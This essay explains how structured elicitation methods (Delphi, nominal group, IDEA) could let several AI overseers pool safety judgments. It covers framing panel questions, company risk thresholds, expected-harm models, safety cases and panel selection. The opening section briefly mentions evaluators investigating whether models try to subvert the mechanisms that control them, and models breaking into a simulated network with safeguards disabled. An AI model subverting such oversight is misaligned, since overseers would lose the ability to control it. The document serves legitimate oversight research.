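# Delphi and other structured ways for several overseers of AI to reach a joint safety judgment

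## Why overseers of AI might pool their judgments, and the three procedures in outline

Structured elicitation uses a fixed procedure to get estimates from several experts and combine them. In the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, experts answer the same question privately, a neutral organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. The nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) also begin with private work but add a discussion. Medical bodies use Delphi to help write clinical guidelines, and conservation scientists have used closely related methods to assess threatened species.

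The same procedures could serve overseers of AI, meaning the state institutes, regulators, auditors and independent evaluators that judge whether an AI system is safe enough. Several of these bodies now examine models from the same developers. Each holds part of the evidence and forms its own view, and a government that has to act on their opinions must work out for itself how to combine them.

### The overseers in late 2026

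The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state institute, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had lately been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European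 Commission's AI Office also runs tests. It was one of three bodies that carried out the cybersecurity part of an international exercise in 2025, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Independent evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, access close to that of its own employees. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators there. OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies chose their own reviewers, which some experts regard as a threat to the reviewers' independence.

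### Why their judgments of one model can differ

Equally competent overseers can disagree about a model, most obviously because they have seen different things. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third, with similar publication rights and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though it is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The publication rules matter as much as the access, because a first-tier evaluator might be unable to tell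 a panel of fellow overseers why it holds its view.

Overseers' access to evidence also differs by country. AISI wrote in September that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister later confirmed the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An overseer may therefore have thorough results on one developer's newest model and only published documents on another's.

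Even overseers inside the same company examine different parts of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the work is divided at OpenAI. METR assesses monitoring and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire analyses models while they are training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs after training. All four could do careful work and still reach different levels of concern, because each is looking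 for a different kind of failure.

Differences in testing methods also cause results to vary. According to Singapore AISI, when members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, jointly ran a pilot test of one model, they recorded their methods and discussed how the differences had affected the results. Nine members took part in the network's third exercise, on AI agents. UK AISI says the aim was to align their approaches to testing.

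Two overseers can also read the same result differently. Zero Energy is a good example because AISI published so many caveats with it. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no security staff responding to intrusions, one of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. One overseer might conclude from the perfect record that well-defended companies are already exposed, while another might think that a competent security team would have stopped the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but in the same post warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security. Neither remark includes a probability, and a panel would need one from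 each member to see how far they disagreed.

The same gap shows in a dispute over Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Among other things, METR objected to a survey on use of the model. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A reviewer can find an argument weak and still believe its conclusion, so readers can't tell from this finding alone how likely METR thinks a catastrophe is.

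A safety judgment sometimes rests on the opinions of very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong essay on Anthropic's judgment of the chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, points out that much of this judgment rested on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an average of three opinions, each person's mistakes carry a third of the weight.

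### Pooling, and how a committee can lose the benefit

Pooling means combining several judgments so that their separate errors partly cancel. Suppose two overseers each estimate how often a model would succeed at a certain attack. One says 10% and the other says 28%, and extensive testing later puts the true rate at 20%. The first estimate was 10 points too low and the second was 8 points too high, but their average, 19%, is only one point off.

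For squared errors the gain has an exact form. Write *t* for the true value, *x* for the individual estimates and *m* for their average:

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the panellists' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates around the average. In the example, the panellists' average squared error is (100 + 64) / 2 = 82, the spread is 81, and the difference is 1. Because the spread can never be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the panellists' average squared error. The average can be less accurate than the best panellist, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. Averaging helps only if the panellists' errors differ. If both overseers trust the same flawed test, they will err on the same side, and averaging cannot remove an error they share.

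Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate toward it. An overseer who would have estimated a 20% success rate from the test results alone may settle on 8% if she first reads in the developer's own report that the rate is 5%. This can happen even if the number is irrelevant or comes from someone she does not respect.

Herding is following other people's judgments instead of reporting what one's own evidence supports. Suppose the second of the two overseers in the earlier example hears the first say 10% before giving his own figure, and drops from 28% to 14%. The average is now 12%, eight points off instead of one, and the two estimates are closer together, which an onlooker could easily mistake for a sign of accuracy. Convergence does not always make the average worse. If both had moved halfway towards their average, to 14.5% and 23.5%, the average would still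 be 19%. Convergence does harm when the estimates move mostly one way, towards whoever spoke first or has the most influence.

Herding can also be sensible for the follower. An evaluator with narrow access knows that METR has seen far more of Anthropic's systems, and deferring to METR may well improve that evaluator's own estimate. But the panel then counts METR's evidence twice and loses whatever the other evaluator had noticed.

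Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an overseer is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they assign 20% will happen. An overseer can be badly calibrated just by being too sure, without any influence from other people, and so can a whole panel. There is no record of the worst outcomes of AI to check anyone's calibration against, so any check has to use questions that do get an answer, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by a particular date.

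An ordinary committee of overseers might discuss Zero Energy as follows. The chair circulates a draft conclusion before the meeting, which anchors everyone's judgment. The institute that ran the test speaks first and names a figure for the risk, so everyone who follows knows the figure and who gave it. A small institute that depends on larger ones for access to models has a reason not to quarrel with them, and a delegate who had privately thought the risk twice as high may decide that objecting is not worth the trouble. The minutes record agreement. Since nobody wrote down an estimate beforehand, no one can later find out how much of that agreement existed before the meeting.

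### Three procedures

In a Delphi, the panellists (the people or bodies who give estimates) traditionally never meet. A neutral facilitator, who gives no estimates, sends each of them the question. In the first round, every panellist privately returns an estimate with a rationale, the written reasons for it. The facilitator then sends out feedback, typically the middle estimate, the range and the rationales, without revealing who gave which figures or reasons. In a second round, panellists revise or keep their estimates. Further rounds follow until the panel meets a stopping rule, such as a set number of rounds or estimates that no longer move. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would affect warfare, and had experts judge the probability and intensity of enemy attacks. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer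 published an account of it in 1963.

The nominal group technique puts the panel in one room and controls who speaks when. The facilitator states the question, and everyone writes down ideas in silence for about ten minutes. Panellists then take turns reading out one item at a time, without debate, while the facilitator records the items on a flip chart. Next they discuss what the items mean. Each panellist then privately ranks the items or votes on them, and the facilitator adds up the results. Everyone knows who proposed each item, and only the votes are secret. "Nominal" refers to the silent stage, when the members are a group in name only. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced the technique in 1971 to help organisations identify problems and plan programmes. It was a tool for producing and sorting ideas, and its use for estimating probabilities came later.

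The IDEA protocol combines parts of both. Panellists first investigate the question alone and give a private estimate, usually a low figure, a high figure and a best guess. The facilitator shows the panel these estimates without names, and the panel discusses them in person or remotely. The discussion is meant to settle what the question means and to share evidence, and panellists do not have to agree. Each panellist then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, for instance by averaging. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed the protocol in the 2010s, and users have since applied it in conservation, biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting.

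The procedures differ most in what they allow after the overseers make their first private judgments. Discussion and feedback can give an overseer information that ought to change her estimate, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, but they also create pressure to conform, and it is hard to have one without the other. Most of the evidence on whether any of the three procedures keeps the gain from pooling while limiting anchoring and herding comes from medicine, conservation, forecasting and laboratory experiments, so applying it to AI requires a further inference. A separate question is whether a panel's estimate can support a safety verdict, given that the overseers answer to different governments, hold different evidence and may have to decide before any outcome can show whether they were right.

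## Turning "is this model safe?" into questions a panel can answer

Averaging can cancel out panellists' errors only if they are all estimating the same quantity, which is the true value *t* in the formula for the error of an average. The question "Is this model safe?" doesn't specify that quantity. Suppose three overseers each answer with a probability of serious harm. One says 2%, thinking of a company that sells access to the model with all its safeguards running. Another says 30%, because she imagines that criminals have obtained the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and removed the safeguards. The third says 10%, but he would count a hospital losing its records for a day as serious harm. Their average, 14%, doesn't estimate any single quantity.

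The word "safe" also mixes facts with values. A panel can estimate how likely a certain harm is, but how much of that harm people should accept is a value judgment. Somebody has to make that judgment by choosing a cut-off before the estimate can become a verdict. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) have long stated the circumstances in the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a definition under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A panel's question also needs to specify the application and the environment.

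### Why the companies' thresholds are poor questions

Overseers might hope to take their questions from the thresholds that AI developers publish, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger safeguards or a halt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the versions examined, the main thresholds amounted to the following.

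| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Biological weapons, lower level | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
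| Automated AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

Two overseers could agree on every fact about a model's hacking ability and still disagree about whether it had crossed the cyber threshold, because companies define that threshold differently. OpenAI defines it by what a model can do and DeepMind by the harm that would follow, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic postponed its decision on cyberattacks in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in February 2026.

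The three companies' wording on biological weapons is more similar, but it may still be hard to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold, and that on a very literal reading of its upper one, which covers novel weapons, "many models already" gave significant help. If the company that wrote these thresholds struggles to apply them, a panel of outsiders will probably do no better.

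Two models that came out in April 2026 show what the differences meant in practice. Testers ran both on a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and allowed each run 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as having reached the "High" cyber threshold, added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the results. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

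That comparison covers only formal triggers, not any other steps Anthropic may have taken to limit the model. Ten runs are also very few. Anterola and colleagues put the exact interval for 2 successes out of 10 at roughly 3% to 56%, and the same method gives about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. They propose a common minimum under which any completed attack would trigger stronger safeguards, provided that testers fix the token budget and the software around the model in advance. Success rates kept rising with the budget and showed no sign of levelling off, so the question of whether a model "can" carry out the attack has no definite answer unless it specifies a budget.

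Different wordings can describe the same amount of progress. Anthropic's doubled rate of AI progress, kept up for a year, produces one extra year of progress. OpenAI's fivefold rate, kept up for "several months", produces 4 × 3 = 12 extra months if "several" means three. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a shared threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, and they tried it on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best score on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) had risen by 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well short of five. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so it doesn't need a panel. A panel would be more useful for judging whether AI's own contribution to research caused the speed-up or the company had simply used more computing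 power.

### Expected harm as three smaller questions

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues translate the thresholds into expected harm, the average harm per year from a given type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack. A further factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model, with ordinary public access set at 1.

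For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half of these succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. A model as capable as Mythos Preview is assumed to add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, the rate on the simulated network, adding $12 billion. Across ten types of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the developer's interface, $135.8 billion if the developer publishes the weights, and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access.

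These inputs are the authors' own priors, or starting guesses. The authors say a mature version would replace them with estimates elicited through the IDEA protocol, incident data and audits of safeguards. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, an estimate of the cost of global cybercrime with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The dollar amounts are therefore of little use as forecasts.

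The structure is still useful for writing panel questions. It separates quantities that different experts can estimate: an analyst of criminal groups may have a good idea of the number of attempts, a professional penetration tester of the success rate, and an insurer of the losses. It also shows how much depends on the release condition, since the answer for the same model differs more than 400-fold between published weights and vetted access. The drawback is that errors multiply. If a panel guesses twice the true value on all three questions, its estimate of expected harm is eight times too high.

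A yearly average can also hide the risk overseers fear most, a single catastrophic incident. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common, low-skill crime, spread over a huge number of small losses. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is concerned with single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The yearly average doesn't show how likely such an incident is, so the panel needs a separate question about that.

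For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues put no numbers into the formula. Sophisticated attacks have almost never happened, so there is no record of attempts, successes or casualties against which to check expert estimates. Anterola and colleagues would have panels estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. They think the main obstacle to a common threshold is the lack of estimates for the practical stages, as opposed to planning. Elicitation could supply those estimates, though nobody could check them afterwards.

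### Splitting a safety case into claims

A panel can also judge the claims in a safety case one at a time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this with part of a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. In one branch of the argument, the developer claims that it would need at most seven days to notice a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within another five days, and it switches the model off within one more.

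Each of the three rests on a piece of evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for instance that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. There is one more assumption, that the three claims together are enough. The branch therefore has seven components, and it holds only if all seven do. If they are independent, the probability of that is their product. For equal confidence *p* in each component and 95% confidence overall:

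*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993

Each component needs about 99.3%. With 95% for each, the whole branch gets only 70%. Barrett and colleagues also tried illustrative figures, including 60% for the evidence on detection, and got about 20%.

In practice the components won't be independent, because the same team and budget may be behind detection, revision and shutdown. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts about each component. Seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%, so each component again needs 99.3% confidence, however the failures are linked. If the seven could fail only together, 95% for each would be enough. The panel therefore needs between 95% and 99.3% confidence in each component, and to say where in that range, panellists would have to judge how much one failure makes the others more likely.

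People probably can't judge claims this finely. An overseer whose 99.3% is well calibrated is wrong about once in 140 claims, and it would take hundreds of claims with known outcomes to tell her apart from a colleague who is right 98% of the time. Yet seven components at 98% give only 87% overall. Every further claim that is less than certain also lowers the total, so a more thorough argument ends up with a lower figure. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence again, but leave open whether realistic methods can reach the levels that the most serious harms would require.

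They also describe two ways to word the top claim. A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, but evaluators may then have little confidence in the argument. Or it can claim that the probability of harm above a stated sum of money or number of deaths is no more than some percentage. The evidence may support this weaker claim better. It also suits a panel, because panellists can estimate that probability directly and compare their answer with the developer's. The smaller claims then help panellists find where they disagree, and nobody has to multiply seven uncertain estimates to reach the result.

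### Asking experts what a benchmark result means

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, put narrower questions of this sort to human experts in two studies. The pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of a cyberattack on a large American company, in which a criminal group that has already got in through a phishing email must create and deploy working malware. Panellists estimated the probability that the group would succeed with help from a language model, assuming that a particular task was the hardest the model could solve. The five tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them.

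SaferAI invited twenty experts from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop with two groups. For each task, participants had 7.5 minutes to read the material and privately enter an estimate with a short rationale, 5 minutes to see and discuss their group's estimates, and 2.5 minutes to revise their own. The researchers had told them that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The panel put it at 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench by mid-2026, so the higher range now roughly applies to existing models.

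Most of that range came from a difference between the two groups. Group A thought many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard puzzles. Group B gave lower figures because it thought the puzzles are isolated exercises, whereas real malware development is messy. Murray and colleagues describe the groups as having converged on separate rationales during discussion, but the individual estimates suggest the groups already differed. Before discussing the second task, the four members of group A gave 35% to 55% and the three in group B gave 25% to 30%. They had all discussed the first task by then, so these numbers still reflect some group influence. With seven people, we can't separate that influence from the chance of who sat in which group.

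Wording also caused trouble. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. On the easiest task, one panellist gave 75% and the other six gave 25% to 35%. After the discussion, the first panellist changed their estimate to 30%, which looks more like a corrected misunderstanding than a change of mind. Other panellists wanted to know how well the victim defended itself, how much time the criminals had, how good they were at using a language model, and whether the model could solve the task every time or had solved it once. Panellists who made different unstated assumptions about these points were estimating different things, and the averages combine those estimates.

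The design may have steered the estimates too. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The 25% baseline made the question clearer by showing what the model's help was being added to, but everyone also saw it before estimating. On the easiest task, all seven final answers fell between 25.5% and 30%. This may be anchoring to the baseline or a sensible view of an easy puzzle, and it would have taken a second panel without the baseline to tell which.

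In the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a facilitated discussion in between. The researchers had built models of nine different attacks, and the panel worked on one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. For AI systems of increasing ability, the experts estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. (Anterola and colleagues cite the study under the name of Steve Barrett, who also led the work on safety cases.)

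The experts differed much more in their estimates of numbers and amounts of money than in their estimates of probabilities. Some of this is inevitable, because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1 while a count of attackers has no upper limit. The spread also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable systems, which are the ones overseers most need to judge. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

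Their questions involve two compromises that any panel would face. An attacker may have to move between machines several times, and find it easier each time, but panellists gave one probability covering all these moves because a finer question would have been too complicated. The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities, either because they got around its safeguards or because they altered a model with published weights. An overseer judging a product with its safeguards running would also need estimates of how often those safeguards fail.

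Splitting the question also takes experts' time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the group's account of its general approach, describes risk models with tens of parameters, each of which needs an estimate at five levels of AI ability. With twenty parameters, each expert would make a hundred estimates in the first round and another hundred in the second. The group therefore let experts work through the two rounds separately and over a longer period.

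### Four steps for each estimate

A single figure conceals how unsure a panellist is. The same methodology uses the IDEA protocol's four-step question format, whose purpose is to reduce overconfidence. For each quantity, the panellist answers in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

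The best estimate comes third because of anchoring. Someone who starts with "20%" tends to move only a few points each way and give too narrow a range. If she starts at the low end, she has to think of reasons why the attack would usually fail, and then of reasons why it would usually succeed, before she commits to a figure in between. This order reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it, because she may already have a number in mind.

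The panellist states her confidence last because she has to give a range before she can judge it. Her answer also lets the facilitator compare her range with other people's. Suppose she gives a low of 10%, a high of 40% and a best estimate of 20%, with 60% confidence in the range, and the facilitator wants everyone's range at 90% confidence. A common method multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 5% to 50%. Without the confidence figures, a cautious panellist's wide range and a bold one's narrow range might look like a disagreement about the model when the two only meant different things by "plausible".

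This last step works for quantities that somebody could later count or measure, such as the share of 50 test runs in which a model succeeds. It makes less sense for the probability of a single event, because people can observe whether the event happens but not a "true" probability that the range could contain. For such questions, panels usually use only the first three steps.

### One bad question, rewritten

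An overseer might draft this for a panel: "How likely is Model X to enable a serious cyberattack?" Here is a version that panellists could answer:

> On 1 April 2027 the developer opens the 3 March version of Model X to the public through its paid interface. The safeguards described in the evidence pack stay active throughout the following year. What is the probability that, by 31 March 2028, at least one cyberattack in which attackers used this version causes more than $1 billion in direct losses?

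The evidence pack is the set of test results and documents that every panellist receives before the first round. The version's date matters because developers update their models. The question names the safeguards because otherwise one panellist might assume they are switched off, as testers had done for AISI's Zero Energy tests, while another pictures the finished product. The release condition rules out published weights, and the question gives a period and a sum of money instead of using the words "likely" and "serious".

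Investigators may never find out which model the attackers used, so the reworded question should name a body that will decide the answer and a date by which it will do so. If rival models of equal ability are already on sale, a high estimate may reflect the state of cybercrime more than the risk from Model X. The panel should therefore estimate the probability of any attack on that scale twice, once assuming that the developer releases Model X and once assuming that it keeps the model in-house, and take the difference as the risk that the release adds.

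Because the event is so rare, panellists could wait years without learning how good their estimates were. It therefore helps to add a question that testers can settle within weeks: in how many of 50 runs will this version of Model X complete the whole Zero Energy attack, with the safeguards on and a budget of 100 million tokens per run?

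## Choosing the panel and giving it the evidence

Five overseers who make the same mistakes will reach a joint judgment little better than one of them would reach alone. The facilitator therefore has to consider how correlated the panellists' errors are, as well as how many people to invite.

### What extra members add

Suppose *n* panellists are equally good. Each one's error averages zero over many questions and has variance *s*² (the average squared error). Any two panellists' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. The error of the panel's average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. The variance of that sum contains *n* terms of *s*², one for each panellist, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives:

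variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding members reduces only the second part, (1 − *r*)/*n*. The first part, *r*, is the error the panellists share, and it stays the same however many people join.

With five panellists and *r* = 0.5, the variance is *s*²(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6*s*². The variance for *k* independent judges is *s*²/*k*, so this panel is equivalent to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding panellists at the same *r* lowers the variance towards 0.5*s*², the variance for two independent judges, so a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. The table gives the equivalent number of independent judges for other cases.

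| Correlation *r* | 5 panellists | 10 panellists | 20 panellists | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Five panellists whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 give a more accurate joint estimate than twenty whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

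Correlations of this size occur among real experts. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used questions with known answers to check whether experts' middle estimates fell above or below the truth. One panel of eight, part of a joint American and European study of nuclear accidents, had an average correlation of about 0.55. All eight experts erred on the same side on 10 of the panel's 23 questions. If their errors were independent, this would be expected less than once. Five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents had a correlation of 0.32. These figures are based only on the direction of each error, not its size, so they give at best a rough idea of *r*.

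Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in about half of the panels they tested. I suspect this understates how common dependence is, because a short test can easily miss a correlation. Of the 11 panels they tested on at least 19 known-answer questions, 10 showed dependence.

### Why overseers may err together

Overseers of AI may make the same mistakes for several reasons. They may all rely on tests that the developer supplied. If they run their own tests with the same benchmark, they may all overrate a model that does well only on puzzles, as one group in SaferAI's pilot feared. Staff who trained in the same few laboratories may share blind spots, for instance about how criminal groups work.

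A new member whose errors differ from the others' can improve a panel's average judgment more than another good member of the usual kind. Suppose three evaluators each have error variance *s*², and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average has a variance of 0.87*s*². Adding a fourth evaluator like them would lower it only to 0.85*s*², but adding an insurance analyst whose errors are unrelated to theirs would lower it to 0.55*s*², or to 0.61*s*² if her error variance were twice theirs. Someone whose errors are large enough will still make the average worse, so this doesn't justify inviting people who know nothing about the question.

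### Reputation and accuracy

The most respected people in a field are the obvious choices for a panel. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether more respected experts are also more accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions. Each group then answered five to ten of these questions, before and after a discussion.

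Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between their self-ratings and their peers' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups of strangers. But peer ratings predicted accuracy poorly. None of the twelve correlations between rating and accuracy (two for each workshop) was statistically significant.

That evidence is weaker than it may sound, because with 13 to 25 people in a workshop, only a fairly strong relationship would have reached significance. In nine of the twelve correlations, better-regarded people tended to be more accurate. Burgman and colleagues also found that the group average did about as well as the best-regarded person or better, but they compared the group's estimates after discussion with that person's estimates before it, which favours the group. The study supports the conclusion that reputation is a poor way to find the one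 best estimator, but it does not show that reputation is unrelated to accuracy.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found a similar result with 76 people who made predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy. The most accurate people were not among those whom peers had recommended, so a facilitator who relied on recommendations alone would have missed them. Peers had named 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the men's 80% ranges typically contained the true value only 61% of the time, against 81% for the women, who gave wider ranges.

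Burgman and colleagues note that experience helps people like weather forecasters, who learn quickly whether they were right. Long experience of testing models may therefore improve an overseer's predictions of test results but do little for her estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because she gets no such feedback on them.

The facilitator should choose people who know different things. On a ransomware panel, one member might know the model's test record and another how the criminals operate. All members also need to be able to express what they know as a probability. Hemming and colleagues treat this as a separate skill, and a short training session can help with it.

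### How many panellists

In the reef study, random groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 participants who stayed to the end. In the first round, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042 (lower is better), the typical group 0.032 and the whole crowd 0.030. Participants had not yet seen each other's answers, so social influence can't explain why the crowd did little better than the groups, but correlated errors could. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people because some will leave, as 18 of their 76 did.

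Other fields use panels of about this size. Many of the studies listed by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) had between 4 and 14 experts, including a panel of nine that estimated how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has standing panels of 11 to 21 members, according to its *External experts*. In health policy, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, see a case for more than ten experts when a decision needs wide acceptance. This political reason for a large panel could well apply to a verdict that several governments are supposed to respect.

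About a dozen panellists, drawn from as many different organisations as possible, seems sensible for a joint judgment of an AI model. Two colleagues who ran the same tests together will probably add little more than one would. The same is true of simulated panellists, since copies of one language model are likely to share its errors.

### Individuals or official delegates

An overseer could send an official delegate who must state its agreed position, or nominate someone who gives her own opinion. Suppose a state institute agrees on an estimate of 5% in an internal meeting, and its delegate submits that figure in the first round. The estimate is private only in a formal sense, because a committee with a chair and a draft has already discussed it. If the panel then learns that a test was faulty, the delegate can't change the figure without asking her superiors. And if two institutes have agreed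 on a common position beforehand, their two estimates provide only as much information as one.

Delegates do have advantages. An institute is more likely to stand by a verdict that its representative helped reach, and a delegate can promise to run further tests or release a document. An institute might also worry that a nominee speaking for herself will embarrass it.

The studies by Burgman and Hemming recruited individuals, so they don't show how much accuracy a panel of delegates would lose. I think individuals should make the estimates and delegates should then negotiate the verdict. European food regulation divides the work similarly. EFSA assesses the risks, and the European Commission is mainly responsible for deciding what to do about them, according to EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment*.

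This division won't make a nominee fully independent, because she still works for the institute and may depend on it for promotion. In a small panel, her colleagues may also guess which anonymous estimate is hers. The overseers could publish a promise not to instruct their nominees or ask them afterwards what figures they gave. A government could still pressure its employee to reveal her figures, but it would have to break that promise.

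### Developer staff and other interests

Developer staff often know the model best, and may be the only people who can say whether a monitoring system covers all traffic or why a training run went wrong. They also have the most to lose from an unfavorable verdict. Soares and colleagues point out that even experts without an explicit conflict of interest can overestimate how likely good outcomes are, and someone with shares in the company has a much stronger incentive to do so.

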